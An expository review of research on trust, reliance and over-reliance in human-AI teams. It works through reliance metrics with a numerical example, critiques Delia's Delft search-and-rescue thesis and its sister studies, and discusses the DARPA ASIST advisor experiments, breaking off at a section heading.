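# Over-reliance on AI help in human-agent teams: why offered assistance does not always raise trust or performance

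## What help, trust and reliance mean, and how they are measured

Over-reliance on AI help means using an AI system's help when a person would have done better to reject it, check it or act alone. Researchers study it in human-agent teams, in which at least one person and one AI system or robot work interdependently towards a shared goal. The concern predates present-day AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation had malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. It also describes paper mills where operators undercut the benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them. Human-factors researchers call it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately, as the crew did, and disuse when people reject capabilities that would have helped them.

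More help from an AI does not always increase trust, and more trust does not always improve results. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, observe that people who can override an AI's recommendations often follow wrong ones and override right ones, even when the AI also provides explanations. Working out which of these happened in a given experiment requires knowing how "trust" was measured, because studies have used the word for both a questionnaire score and the act of following advice.

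### An everyday team

A driver on her way to work and her AI navigation assistant share the goal of getting her there by nine. She steers, watches the road and knows the town, while the assistant tracks traffic across the whole city and alerts her when conditions change. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 studies by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), counts one person and one agent as a team if the agent is fairly autonomous and the two work towards a shared goal. It excludes people who merely use an AI-supported tool. This distinction is hard to apply because much of the evidence on reliance comes from experiments in which an AI recommends an answer and a person decides, which is teamwork only in a limited sense.

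Unrequested help is help the assistant gives on its own initiative, such as announcing a detour. One-use help is useful only the first time the driver hears it, such as an explanation that the left lane of a certain street is reserved for buses before ten o'clock. Absorbed help is the part of a week's prompts that the driver notices, understands and uses.

The driver's reliance is what she does with the assistant's help, regardless of how she feels about it. She may turn where the assistant tells her to, let it choose the whole route, or ask it for directions every few minutes. She over-relies if she follows it into a street she can see is flooded. Appropriate reliance would mean taking the detours that save time and ignoring the ones that waste it, though this is hard to do in traffic.

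### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and performance

Lee and See defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. A driver with an empty road and an hour to spare has little at stake, so if she follows the assistant, that is poor evidence that she trusts it. Lee and See borrowed from social psychology the idea that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. On this account, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Whether trust leads to reliance depends on factors such as workload, self-confidence, and whether there is time to switch the automation on.

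The other widely used definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), is that trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) reconciles the two definitions with the example of a car navigation system. A driver may say that she trusts it to find the best route at rush hour and then stay on her usual road. The example separates trust as an attitude, which she states, from trust as an intention, which shows in how she drives. In the paper's model, a person weighs how trustworthy the agent seems against how well she expects to do without it. A driver who judges the assistant accurately can therefore still follow it when she shouldn't, because she underrates her own sense of direction. A questionnaire item such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures only how trustworthy the agent seems.

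Trustworthiness is how far a teammate, human or artificial, deserves to be relied on. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman based it on ability, benevolence and integrity. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) explains ability as how well the trusted party can do the task, benevolence as how far its actions match the trusting party's goals and motivations, and integrity as how far they match the trusting party's values. A navigation assistant with outdated traffic data lacks ability. One that steers drivers past a sponsor's petrol stations lacks benevolence, and one that recommends speeding past a school lacks integrity, at least if the driver objects to speeding there.

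The same questions apply to the person. If the assistant asks the driver to confirm that a road is closed, the usefulness of her answer depends on whether she can see the barrier, wants the trip to succeed and reports honestly. An experiment may measure her trust in the assistant or her own trustworthiness as a teammate, and a finding about one does not apply to the other, because good help could make her more trustworthy without raising her trust in the assistant.

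Schoeffer and colleagues argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice after deciding it is still the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated moderately with following the AI's advice (r = .425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that trust scores do not show whether reliance was appropriate. A person may rate a system highly simply because it agrees with her.

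How often a person follows advice does not determine how well the team performs. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten decisions in which the AI is right on seven. A person who follows seven of its ten recommendations may get 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the decisions correct, depending on which seven. Trust can also be well calibrated, meaning that it matches the agent's actual capability, without leading to good results. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, cites conflicting experiments on calibration and concludes that calibration alone is not enough for superior performance. The report also suggests that distrust may be a separate attitude with its own causes, whereas Abbass and colleagues describe a questionnaire study in which trust and distrust were opposites. Given this disagreement, a low trust score cannot be assumed to indicate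 distrust.

### From an offer to a result

Performance also depends on situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the three levels of Endsley's account, the dominant one. At level 1, a person perceives the important elements of the situation, as when a driver sees brake lights ahead. At level 2, she understands what they mean for her goal, in this case that the junction has jammed and she will be late. At level 3, she anticipates what comes next, a queue that will soon block her exit. Higher levels also affect lower ones, since what she expects directs where she looks.

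Help must similarly go through several steps before it can change a result. The driver has to notice the spoken detour over the sound of the radio. She also has to understand it, and "take the second exit" is useless if she cannot tell which exit counts as the first. Then she has to act correctly in response, which sometimes means rejecting the advice. For the benefit to outlast the trip, she also has to remember the advice, so that next week she stays out of the bus lane with the assistant switched off.

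Experiments usually observe only some of these steps. Researchers can count offers in a message log, use agreement with advice as a measure of action, and use accuracy to check whether the action was correct. Only a later test without the agent can show what the person remembered, and this step has had less attention. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies score reliance one interaction at a time and leave its development over time largely unexplored. An exception is *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that people's learning helps explain appropriate reliance and reported a relationship between the two in an experiment with 100 participants.

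More help may bring no visible benefit for three reasons. The first message may give the person all the help they need, so a second adds nothing. The person may also miss some of the help offered, in which case a count of messages overstates how much they received. Finally, heavy use of help can be a sign that the person is already in difficulty. A driver who asks for directions every minute has probably lost track of where she is, and she arrives late for that reason, however good the directions are. These cases look much alike in a plain correlation between the amount of help and the result. To tell them apart, researchers must assign the help at random or separately measure what the person noticed and understood.

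### One hundred decisions

A made-up example shows how researchers measure whether acting on advice leads to correct answers. A person and an AI separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The person gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. Both are right on 60 questions, only the person on 10, only the AI on 20, and neither on 10.

With two possible answers, the person and the AI agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which makes 70 agreements and 30 disagreements. Suppose the person keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. Her score then depends on how she handles the 30 disagreements, which consist of 20 useful corrections and 10 harmful ones. Always following the AI gives 60 + 20 = 80 correct answers. Perfect selection, taking every useful correction and resisting every harmful one, gives 90. She still gets the last 10 wrong because neither she nor the AI has the right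 answer.

If she accepts 12 of the 20 useful corrections and resists 4 of the 10 harmful ones, she ends with 60 + 12 + 4 = 76.

Schemmer and colleagues describe this behaviour with two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of useful corrections that the person accepts. Its denominator contains every case in which she starts out wrong and the AI is right, and its numerator those in which she then switches to the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of harmful corrections that she resists. Its denominator contains every case in which she starts out right and the AI is wrong, and its numerator those in which she keeps her answer. Here:

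RAIR = 12 / 20 = 60%

RSR = 4 / 10 = 40%

Final score = 60 + (20 × RAIR) + (10 × RSR) = 76

Quite different people can reach the same score.

| Behaviour | Useful corrections accepted (of 20) | Harmful corrections resisted (of 10) | RAIR | RSR | Correct (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 10 | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Always follows the AI | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| The person in the example | 12 | 4 | 60% | 40% | 76 |
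| A credulous person | 16 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 76 |
| A sceptical person | 6 | 10 | 30% | 100% | 76 |
| Perfect selection | 20 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 90 |

A credulous person who never catches a harmful correction can be just as accurate as a sceptical person who catches them all. Training that helps one of them a lot might not help the other.

The person in the example accepts 12 of 20 useful corrections and 6 of 10 harmful ones, which is 60% of each. She cannot tell useful corrections from harmful ones, and would do as well on average by accepting 60% of them at random. She still gains six points over working alone because the AI offers twice as many useful corrections as harmful ones.

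*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalizes a related separation. It treats reliance as the probability of following a recommendation, and distinguishes between the loss caused by relying too much or too little and the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart. A rough version of this calculation can be applied to this person, who switched her answer 18 times. If all 18 switches had been useful corrections, she would have scored 60 + 18 + 10 = 88. Of the 14 points between her 76 and the perfect 90, 12 come from switching on the wrong questions and only 2 from switching too seldom.

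Both rates leave out the 70 agreements. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when the person's first answer already matches the advice, nobody can know whether she relied on the AI or on her own judgment. An older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view and found in 10 of their 22 studies, includes the agreements. By this method, the AI gives right advice 80 times and the person's final answer matches it 72 times, a rate of 90%. It gives wrong advice 20 times and her final answer is wrong in 16 of those cases, an over-reliance rate of 80%. Schemmer and colleagues' method gives 60%, so two papers could report different over-reliance rates for identical behaviour.

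Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agree, so they miss some over-reliance. According to earlier work cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinize its reasoning less. For example, a driver who had doubts about her route may stop checking the map once the assistant confirms it. If both are wrong, she has over-relied on the assistant in the ordinary sense.

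The two rates also require people to answer before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used this sequence at least once. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no independent first answer, and that people may cling to a first answer once they give one. The objection is fair, but without a first answer, a researcher can't tell whether the AI misled someone or the person would have erred anyway. Twenty of the 22 studies also recruited novices, so the typical measured rate describes people with little experience of the task.

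Reporting both rates matters because they can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples accepted more useful corrections than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but resisted fewer harmful corrections than people who saw no explanation. A single combined score can also hide a lack of improvement in one rate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%).

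### Person alone or AI alone

With the AI's help, the person made 76 of the 100 decisions correctly, compared with 70 for the person alone and 80 for the AI alone. Because the person rejected 8 useful corrections, they would have had to resist at least 9 of the 10 harmful ones to beat the AI.

Studies differ in the baseline they use. Schoeffer and colleagues speak of complementarity when the final decisions are better than the AI's alone. Schemmer and colleagues are stricter, counting reliance as appropriate only if the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. By that standard the person in the example fails, as does anyone who always follows a better AI. The sensible baseline depends on the decision being made. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI adviser should compare them with doctors working alone. If it is deciding whether a doctor should review an AI that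 already works well, it should compare the team with the AI alone. The choice of baseline also affects any result pooled across experiments.

The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows the opposite pattern with real people. They asked 200 participants to judge 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, first unaided and then with an AI's verdict, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Participants who saw only the verdict accepted 30% of the useful corrections and resisted 72% of the harmful ones. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it, which was still above the AI's 50%, and the drop was not statistically significant. A second group also saw highlighting on the words that had driven the AI's verdict. That group accepted 39% of the useful corrections, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, but its average trust rating was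 almost the same as the first group's (4.40 against 4.45 on a seven-point scale), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change.

How far a team can exceed both baselines depends on whether the person and the AI make different mistakes. If the person still scores 70 and the AI 80, but the AI is right on every question the person gets right, perfect selection yields 80, the same as always following the AI. If they never err on the same question, perfect selection yields 100. *Human-AI Teaming* cites work reaching a similar conclusion, that calibrating trust makes no difference when the person and the machine have largely the same strengths and weaknesses. It adds that relying on an AI that does a job somewhat worse than a person would can still be sensible if it frees the person's attention for something more important, a benefit that accuracy on a single task does not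 measure.

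## A search-and-rescue game in which the agent offered help

Delia's (2022) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Assisting agent's effect on the trustworthiness of their human teammate*, tested whether an AI teammate that offers help makes its human partner more trustworthy. The experiment had 20 people in each of two groups. It measured the human's trustworthiness, not their trust in the agent, so it cannot show whether help makes people trust an AI more. Four fellow students ran related studies in the same game, each with a different kind of agent, and their results help explain what Delia's scores measured.

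### The game and the two agents

Each participant played a computer game of urban search and rescue with a simulated robot partner. The pair had ten minutes to find eight victims in a set of rooms and bring them to a drop-off zone in a fixed order. Red characters had severe injuries, yellow ones had mild injuries, and green ones were healthy, so the team could ignore them. The robot could not tell whether a baby was a boy or a girl and could not carry critically injured adults, so it needed the human's help. Players communicated with it by pressing buttons beside a chat window, for example to announce which room they were about to search.

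The control group played with a baseline robot that searched rooms, carried victims, asked for help when it reached its limits and suggested victims to pick up. The helper robot did all of this and also answered questions, picked up victims on request and sent a reminder every minute that help was available. Delia therefore compared a lot of help with a little help, not with no help.

*How does an artificial agent offering help affect human trustworthiness?* (Delia, 2022), a poster about the experiment, gives the wording of six help buttons. Three are questions about the rules: what the commands are, whom the robot can carry and what the colours mean. One is a request for the robot to come and fetch a victim. The other two are questions about how much time is left, and about which victims the team has found so far and where they are.

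The study used the robot's log of the game to score each player's ability, benevolence and integrity from 0 to 1. The ability score depended on speed, the number of moves, the victims saved, the rooms discovered and the share of victims the player personally dropped off. The benevolence score depended on how much players communicated and how quickly they replied. The integrity score depended on whether their messages were true, for instance whether they searched the room they said they would. Overall trustworthiness was the average of the three scores. After the game, players also rated themselves on 15 statements, such as "As a teammate, I kept my promises".

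### Higher logged scores, similar self-ratings

The logged scores were higher in the helper group, but the self-ratings barely differed.

| Score | Baseline robot | Helper robot | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged trustworthiness | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.095 | 0.043 |
| Logged ability | 0.772 | 0.861 | 0.089 | 0.014 |
| Logged benevolence | 0.542 | 0.698 | 0.156 | 0.010 |
| Logged integrity | 0.702 | 0.727 | 0.025 | 0.829 |
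| Self-rated trustworthiness | 0.742 | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.468 |
| Self-rated ability | 0.726 | 0.743 | 0.017 | 0.701 |
| Self-rated benevolence | 0.681 | 0.700 | 0.019 | 0.789 |
| Self-rated integrity | 0.821 | 0.881 | 0.060 | 0.594 |

More than half of the rise in logged trustworthiness came from benevolence, which here means communication. The size of the overall rise is very uncertain. Delia's means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.004 to 0.186, so the helper's effect may have been almost zero or twice the reported size.

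For self-rated trustworthiness, the same calculation gives an interval from about −0.06 to 0.12. That interval includes a rise as large as the logged one, so the data do not show that help changed how people played without changing how they saw themselves. Delia would have had to compare the two changes directly to show that.

Delia suggests that a self-serving bias kept the self-ratings steady, because people like to think well of themselves and the questionnaire used words such as "honour" and "truth". However, self-ratings did change in a sister study. *Towards Trust in Human-AI Teams* (Lindhorst, 2022) gave 20 players a faulty robot that dropped victims in the wrong place, reported finding victims who were in fact healthy and did not report some real ones. These players rated their own benevolence and integrity significantly lower than the control group did, so any self-serving bias did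 not stop a bad partner from affecting their answers.

### How often players used the help

Delia expected players who received help more often to score higher on logged trustworthiness. The correlation was only 0.195, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores, and Delia called it negligible. If it was calculated from the 20 helper participants, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.59. The true correlation could then be anywhere from mildly negative to fairly strong, so the weak result may not need an explanation.

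It is also unclear what the count included. Delia describes it in one place as how often the robot offered help and in another as how often the player relied on it. If it included the reminders, slow players would have received more of them, about ten for someone who needed all ten minutes and about six for someone who finished in six. Since slow players also scored lower on ability, this alone would push the correlation down.

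Delia gives three reasons why more help might not go with higher scores, though the study tested none of them. Many of the help buttons could be used only once, frequent use may be a sign of low awareness, and players may not absorb the help they are offered.

The three questions about rules are the clearest example of help that is useful only once. Suppose the answer that green characters are healthy adds 0.05 to a player's score the first time and nothing after that. Players who press the button once, twice or five times would all gain 0.05, so the number of presses would not correlate with the gain among them, even though the help worked for everyone. The benefit would appear only in a comparison with similar players who never pressed the button.

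This does not apply to every button, because a request to fetch a victim can save time repeatedly and the answer to "how much time do we have left?" constantly changes. Delia could have tested the explanation by counting presses of each button separately. If the explanation is right, scores should stop rising after the first press of a rules button but keep rising with repeated requests to fetch victims.

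Players who were already struggling may also have been more likely to use the rules buttons. In another of the sister studies, *Human trustworthiness when collaborating with a friendly agent* (Rademaker, 2022), the experimenter went through a tutorial page with each participant before the game. If Delia's players had the same introduction, those who later asked what the colours meant had probably missed or forgotten something that others knew.

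This leads to Delia's suggestion that frequent use of help may signal a lack of awareness. If the players who need help most also use it most, their need can hide the benefit. Suppose each use adds 0.05 to the final score. A strong player who would score 0.80 alone uses help once, and a weak player who would score 0.65 alone uses it four times:

Strong player: 0.80 + (1 × 0.05) = 0.85

Weak player: 0.65 + (4 × 0.05) = 0.85

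They finish level. A researcher who sees only the number of uses and the final scores would conclude that three extra uses had achieved nothing, when in fact they had raised the weak player's score by 0.15. The observed slope combines the real effect of each use with the difference in starting points:

Observed slope = 0.05 + (0.65 − 0.80) / (4 − 1) = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0

If the weak player had started at 0.60, the slope would have been negative, and help that worked every time would have looked harmful. Conversely, if strong players use help more because they know better what to ask for, even useless help will appear to work.

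A comparison between people with the help and similar people without it avoids this problem. In the example, the two players would average 0.725 without help and 0.85 with it. So Delia's higher group average and weak correlation are compatible if the two groups were similar to begin with.

The example also implies that scores will vary less when weak players take more help. Consistent with this, the standard deviation of logged trustworthiness in Delia's data was 0.107 in the helper group and 0.171 in the control group. But the helper group's self-ratings also varied less, and its members were closer in age, so the smaller spread may reflect who took part rather than the help.

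Pressing the buttons is an ambiguous sign of awareness. A player who asks which victims the team has found, and where, may have lost track of the game, or may know the situation well and find the button easier than remembering. Using the buttons could also reduce awareness, if players who leave the tracking to the robot stop doing it themselves, a possibility related to studies of people monitoring reliable machines. Delia could have told these cases apart by pausing the game to ask players where the victims were, or by having everyone play one round without the helper first.

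Delia's remaining explanation is that players did not take in all the help offered. The robot sent its reminders and answers through the chat, and other Delft researchers had reason to doubt that players read it. Rademaker lists participants not reading the robot's messages properly among the factors that may have affected the results. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024), 54 people collected products for two agents in a simulated supermarket and rarely looked at the chat.

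A count of messages can understate the effect of help when players leave some messages unread. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the help players absorb correlates with their scores at 0.325, and the number of offers correlates with absorbed help at 0.6. If offers affect scores only when players absorb them, the correlation between offers and scores will be 0.325 × 0.6 = 0.195, the figure Delia found.

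It is more plausible that players failed to absorb reminders than answers. A player who has just asked what the colours mean has a reason to read the reply, and a player who asks the robot to fetch a victim doesn't need to read anything because the robot does the work. A short quiz on the rules after the game would have shown what players had taken in, much as researchers later measured how much chatbot advice members of the public absorb when making medical decisions.

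### Could the help itself raise the scores?

When the helper robot fetches a victim on request, the team saves that victim sooner and the player walks less. The player's ability score included the time taken and the number of victims saved, even when the robot did the carrying. It also included the player's own share of the victims dropped off, which would fall when the robot helped, lowering the score. Still, a higher score could mean that the player had become better at the game, that the robot had done more of the work, or both.

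Lindhorst's study gives a stronger reason to doubt the ability score. Lindhorst tested only whether the faulty robot lowered the player's scores and reported that logged ability did not fall (U = 26, p = 1.0). The U statistic compares every player in one group with every player in the other, which makes 400 pairs here. Lindhorst's figures imply that the player with the faulty robot had the higher ability score in more than 90% of them. The corresponding figure for Delia's helper robot is about 73%.

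Both versions of the ability score seem to depend on how the work is divided as well as on the player's skill. Lindhorst's rose with the number of victims the player found and picked up and the number of rooms they visited. Delia's differed in detail but also included the rooms discovered and the victims the player dropped off. A partner that lies and drops victims may therefore raise people's scores by leaving them with more to do, though it presumably does not make them more able.

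Later researchers at Delft avoided this measure. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had people and a robot move boxes out of a house together. They did not log ability because the game recorded only a joint score, which the robot's mistakes would also have changed.

The benevolence score has a similar weakness. The button for fetching a victim reads "Found X at Y, could you please come pick them up?" If the log counted this as a report of a found victim, then asking for help automatically raised a player's benevolence score. Even if it did not, the helper gave players a practical reason to use the chat, which was to get help. Someone who communicates more for this reason may have no more goodwill towards the robot.

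Two sister studies suggest that players did not need extra help to communicate more. Rademaker's robot was friendly but gave no more practical help than the baseline robot. It told a story about a family holiday interrupted by a computer virus, said that its "personal human" came from the same place as the player, and encouraged or complimented the player during the game. The communication score rose from 0.51 to 0.73, while speed and effectiveness stayed almost the same. Players also answered the robot's questions about a baby's gender more reliably, and the average score rose from 0.69 to a perfect 1.00.

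Dinu, in *Assessing the changes in human trustworthiness*, tested a robot that told players what to do next, though they could ignore it. Logged benevolence also rose in this study, with a test result almost identical to Delia's (t = −2.673, p = .011, against t = −2.694, p = .010). Overall logged trustworthiness did not change significantly. Dinu attributes the rise in benevolence to people's tendency to obey authority, while Delia attributes the rise in the earlier study to the offer of help. Rademaker designed the friendly robot around theories of empathy and mutual liking. A simpler possible explanation is that players communicate more with a robot that engages them more in the chat.

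A robot that asked for help did not produce this effect. In *The effects of an agent asking for help on a human's trustworthiness* (Obame Obiang, 2022), a robot asked players which room it should search next and requested their assistance in the larger rooms. This reliance on players was meant to make them feel committed to the robot. Logged benevolence was 0.58, against 0.56 in the control group (p = 0.82), and overall trustworthiness was lower, at 0.59 against 0.675 (p = 0.25).

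This result is weak evidence against the idea because the statistical tests compared only 8 players with 20 controls (elsewhere, the thesis gives 10 players instead of 8). The 95% interval for the difference in benevolence runs from about −0.14 to 0.18, which includes a rise as large as the one Delia found. The baseline robot also asked for help whenever it reached its limits, so the two groups had fairly similar experiences.

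One of the logged measures listed in Delia's poster is how often players followed the robot's advice, and Rademaker and Lindhorst both counted following a suggestion to pick up a victim as benevolence. None of these measures accounted for whether the suggestion was good, so a player who followed every suggestion would score higher than one who ignored the poor ones. A high score could therefore reflect over-reliance as easily as good teamwork.

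Integrity was also hard to measure because, as Delia notes, the game gave players few opportunities to lie. Some apparent lies may have been mistakes or changes of plan. For example, a player who announced a search of one room and then noticed a victim in another would seem to have broken a promise. The flat integrity score is therefore weak evidence about whether help affects honesty.

The supermarket experiment by Centeio Jorge and colleagues is a more general reason for caution about inferring character from a game log. Participants could help either agent, give up on a task or falsely claim to have finished it, and they rated their own trustworthiness afterwards. These ratings correlated at about 0.5 with the share of one agent's requests that participants completed. The correlations for the separate components of trustworthiness were much weaker, at about 0.3 for benevolence and between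 0 and 0.2 in absolute value for the various measures of ability and integrity.

The researchers could not tell which of the two was closer to the truth, because no independent measure of a person's trustworthiness exists. They concluded that participants' playing strategy mattered most. When asked about their goals, 39 participants chose collecting as many products as possible and 34 chose collecting them as fast as possible. Only 2 chose helping the first agent in particular, and 2 the second. Some said they did not see the agents as teammates at all. If Delia's players thought the same way, they may have sent the robot more messages as a tactic for winning.

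### A shared control group and many tests

Delia's two groups probably differed in who recruited them, as well as in the robot they played with. Each of the five students had to recruit 24 people, 4 of whom went into the control group. The students appear to have pooled these controls, since five contributions of 4 make 20, and Delia and Lindhorst report the same self-rated trustworthiness for their control groups (0.742). Most of Delia's controls were therefore recruited by other students. The thesis does not describe random assignment.

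Four members of the control group were 35 or over, while no one in the helper group was. Older players may have found the game harder, although more control group members reported high gaming experience (8, compared with 5 in the helper group).

Age alone cannot account for the difference in ability. To lower the control average by 0.089, those four players would have had to score about 0.445 less on average than the other 16. A gap that wide would have produced a larger standard deviation than the 0.157 Delia reports. Age could still have had a smaller effect, as could any other differences between the players each student recruited.

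The person running the session may also have affected the results. *Friendly machines and difficult humans*, Rademaker's poster on the friendly-robot study, lists differences in how experimenters explained the game as a possible confounder, along with software lag. If each student ran the sessions for their own recruits, one student explained the game to the whole helper group, while several explained it to the controls. The effect of a particularly clear explanation could then have looked like an effect of the helper.

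Sharing controls also makes the agreement between the sister studies weaker evidence. If those 20 people happened to communicate unusually little, the helper, the friendly robot and the directing robot would all seem to increase communication, so the three positive results are not independent. Benevolence was somewhat lower with Lindhorst's faulty robot than in the control group, though not significantly (p = 0.056), which suggests that the controls were not exceptionally quiet.

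The students also calculated their scores in different ways. Average logged benevolence in the control group was 0.53 for Rademaker, 0.542 for Delia, 0.56 for Obame Obiang and 0.610 for Lindhorst. If these were the same 20 people playing the same games, the choice of formula changed their average by up to 0.08, about half of the effect Delia attributed to help. Delia used the same formula for both groups, so this does not by itself bias the comparison, but a rise of 0.1 has no fixed meaning outside the study.

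Delia compared the groups on eight scores and treated any p-value below 0.05 as significant. With eight independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one such result would be about 34%. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.006, and none of Delia's three significant results meets it. That correction is too strict here because the overall scores are averages of the component scores, so the tests overlap. But if the overall logged score and the overall self-rating are the two main tests, the threshold becomes 0.025, and the headline result's p-value of 0.043 is still above that threshold.

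Delia's experiment gives tentative evidence that players communicate more with a helper robot and that their teams get more done, but much weaker evidence that the help made the players more trustworthy.

### Trust and trustworthiness in the same experiment

The box-moving experiment by Centeio Jorge and colleagues comes closer to linking the human's trustworthiness with trust in the agent, because it measured both. The researchers divided 54 people into two groups, balanced for age, gender and gaming experience, and everyone played two games. The robot worked properly in both games for one group, but for the other it failed in the second game, breaking boxes, putting some in the wrong place and collecting others in the wrong order.

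In the group whose robot failed, average trust in the robot fell from 4.15 to 1.44 on a five-point scale. Self-rated trustworthiness, measured with a slider, fell from 45.7 to 30.6 in this group and rose from 48.0 to 59.3 in the other. Players whose robot failed also took about twice as long to respond to its calls for help (30.4 seconds, up from 15.0), while the other group became faster. The effect on trust was large, but the effects on self-rated trustworthiness and response time were small. The number of times players called for help and how often they carried boxes with the robot did not change significantly.

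Trust in the robot and self-rated trustworthiness correlated at .49. Each explained only about a quarter of the variation in the other, so one cannot substitute for the other. The researchers could not tell whether lower trust caused the change in trustworthiness. People also liked the robot less after it failed, and that may have been the cause.

It is also debatable whether slower help for a failing robot makes someone a worse teammate. If the robot is likely to break the box, a player may do better to carry something else, and ignoring its call for help could be appropriate reliance. The researchers acknowledge that some of what they measured may have been players choosing to be efficient. Players in both groups tried to take the light boxes before the robot could reach them. Those with a working robot said they wanted a higher score, while those with a failing robot said they did not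 trust it to deliver the boxes safely.

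## AI advisors to three-person rescue teams in the ASIST programme

The Delft experiments paired one player with one simulated robot. A much larger programme, Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), gave working AI advisors to teams of three people. Its funder, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), wanted AI that improves how people work together, so the advisors could send messages but not carry victims or clear rubble. An advisor therefore could not raise a team's score by doing part of the work, which avoids one problem with Delia's ability score.

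### The rescue task and the advisors

In ASIST's Study 3, 113 teams searched a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. Fifteen teams had no advisor, 14 had a human advisor, and 84 had one of six AI advisors, with 14 teams for each. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes the task, in which each team played two 17-minute missions online and talked over a voice link.

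Each player had a different role. Only the medic could diagnose and stabilize victims. The engineer moved slowest, could break through rubble and was the only one who knew which rooms were likely to collapse. The transporter moved fastest and could detect from a distance whether a room held a victim. Anyone could carry a victim, but a rescue counted only if the medic had stabilized the victim and a player had brought them to the right zone for their injury. Critical victims needed a second player to stand near the medic during treatment. Players could share what they knew by placing marker blocks, which appeared on a shared map.

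The AI advisors received data on what each player did and saw, where the markers were, and how players had answered surveys before the game, but not on where undiscovered victims were or which route was best. They used these data to estimate what each player knew and intended, an ability the researchers call artificial theory of mind. They then sent text messages to one, two or all three players, for example suggesting that a player tell the others about a shortcut.

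### Advised and unadvised teams

Bendell and colleagues first sorted the teams by their potential for the task and for teamwork. They measured task potential with questionnaires on sense of direction and gaming experience and a timed test of game skills. For teamwork potential, they used a test of reading mental states from people's eyes and questionnaires on attitudes to groups and sociable dominance, a trait linked to reasoning with others and communicating directly. Players counted as high in either kind of potential if they scored above the sample median on at least two of its three measures, and each team received the label that applied to most of its members. "Low potential" is therefore relative to this sample and does not imply incompetence.

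The comparison of advisors covered 53 teams that were either high on both dimensions or low on both, and used only their second mission.

| Measure | Difference between no advisor, human and AI (p) | Did the difference depend on team potential? (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 0.382 | 0.019 |
| Time lost to players trapped by collapses | 0.005 | 0.144 |
| Use of marker blocks | 0.161 | < 0.001 |
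| Victims stabilized but not brought out | 0.965 | 0.821 |

Across all teams, the type of advisor made no significant difference to the mission score. Low-potential teams scored higher with an AI advisor than with none, and gained about as much from it as from a human advisor. High-potential teams did best with a human advisor, and Bendell and colleagues suggest that AI advice may have lowered these teams' scores. If so, that loss could have offset the low-potential teams' gain in the overall average.

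Teams with an advisor lost less time to trapped players, which is the best-supported benefit of having one. Only the engineer knew which rooms were dangerous, so a reminder to share this could give the others information they lacked. With four measures, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.0125. The result for trapped players meets this threshold, but the result for mission score (p = 0.019) does not.

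The gain for low-potential teams also comes from a comparison with very few unadvised teams. Of the 97 teams with complete profiles, 84 had an advisor and 13 did not. If about 55% of those 13 were high on both dimensions or low on both, as in the whole sample, the comparison included about seven unadvised teams, perhaps three or four of them low-potential. One or two bad missions could make a group that small look weak.

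The test that produced the 0.019 also compared all three advisor conditions at once, so the result may partly reflect human advisors' success with strong teams. The paper's claim that AI advisors improved weak teams "across mission outcome measures" is too broad, because the number of victims stabilized but left behind did not change significantly.

The comparison also left out teams with low task potential but high teamwork potential, which had the lowest mission scores. Among teams with AI advisors, those with this profile rated their advisors the most reasonable. They may have valued the advice because they needed it, but their ratings are not evidence that the advice raised their scores.

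### Were the unadvised teams stronger to begin with?

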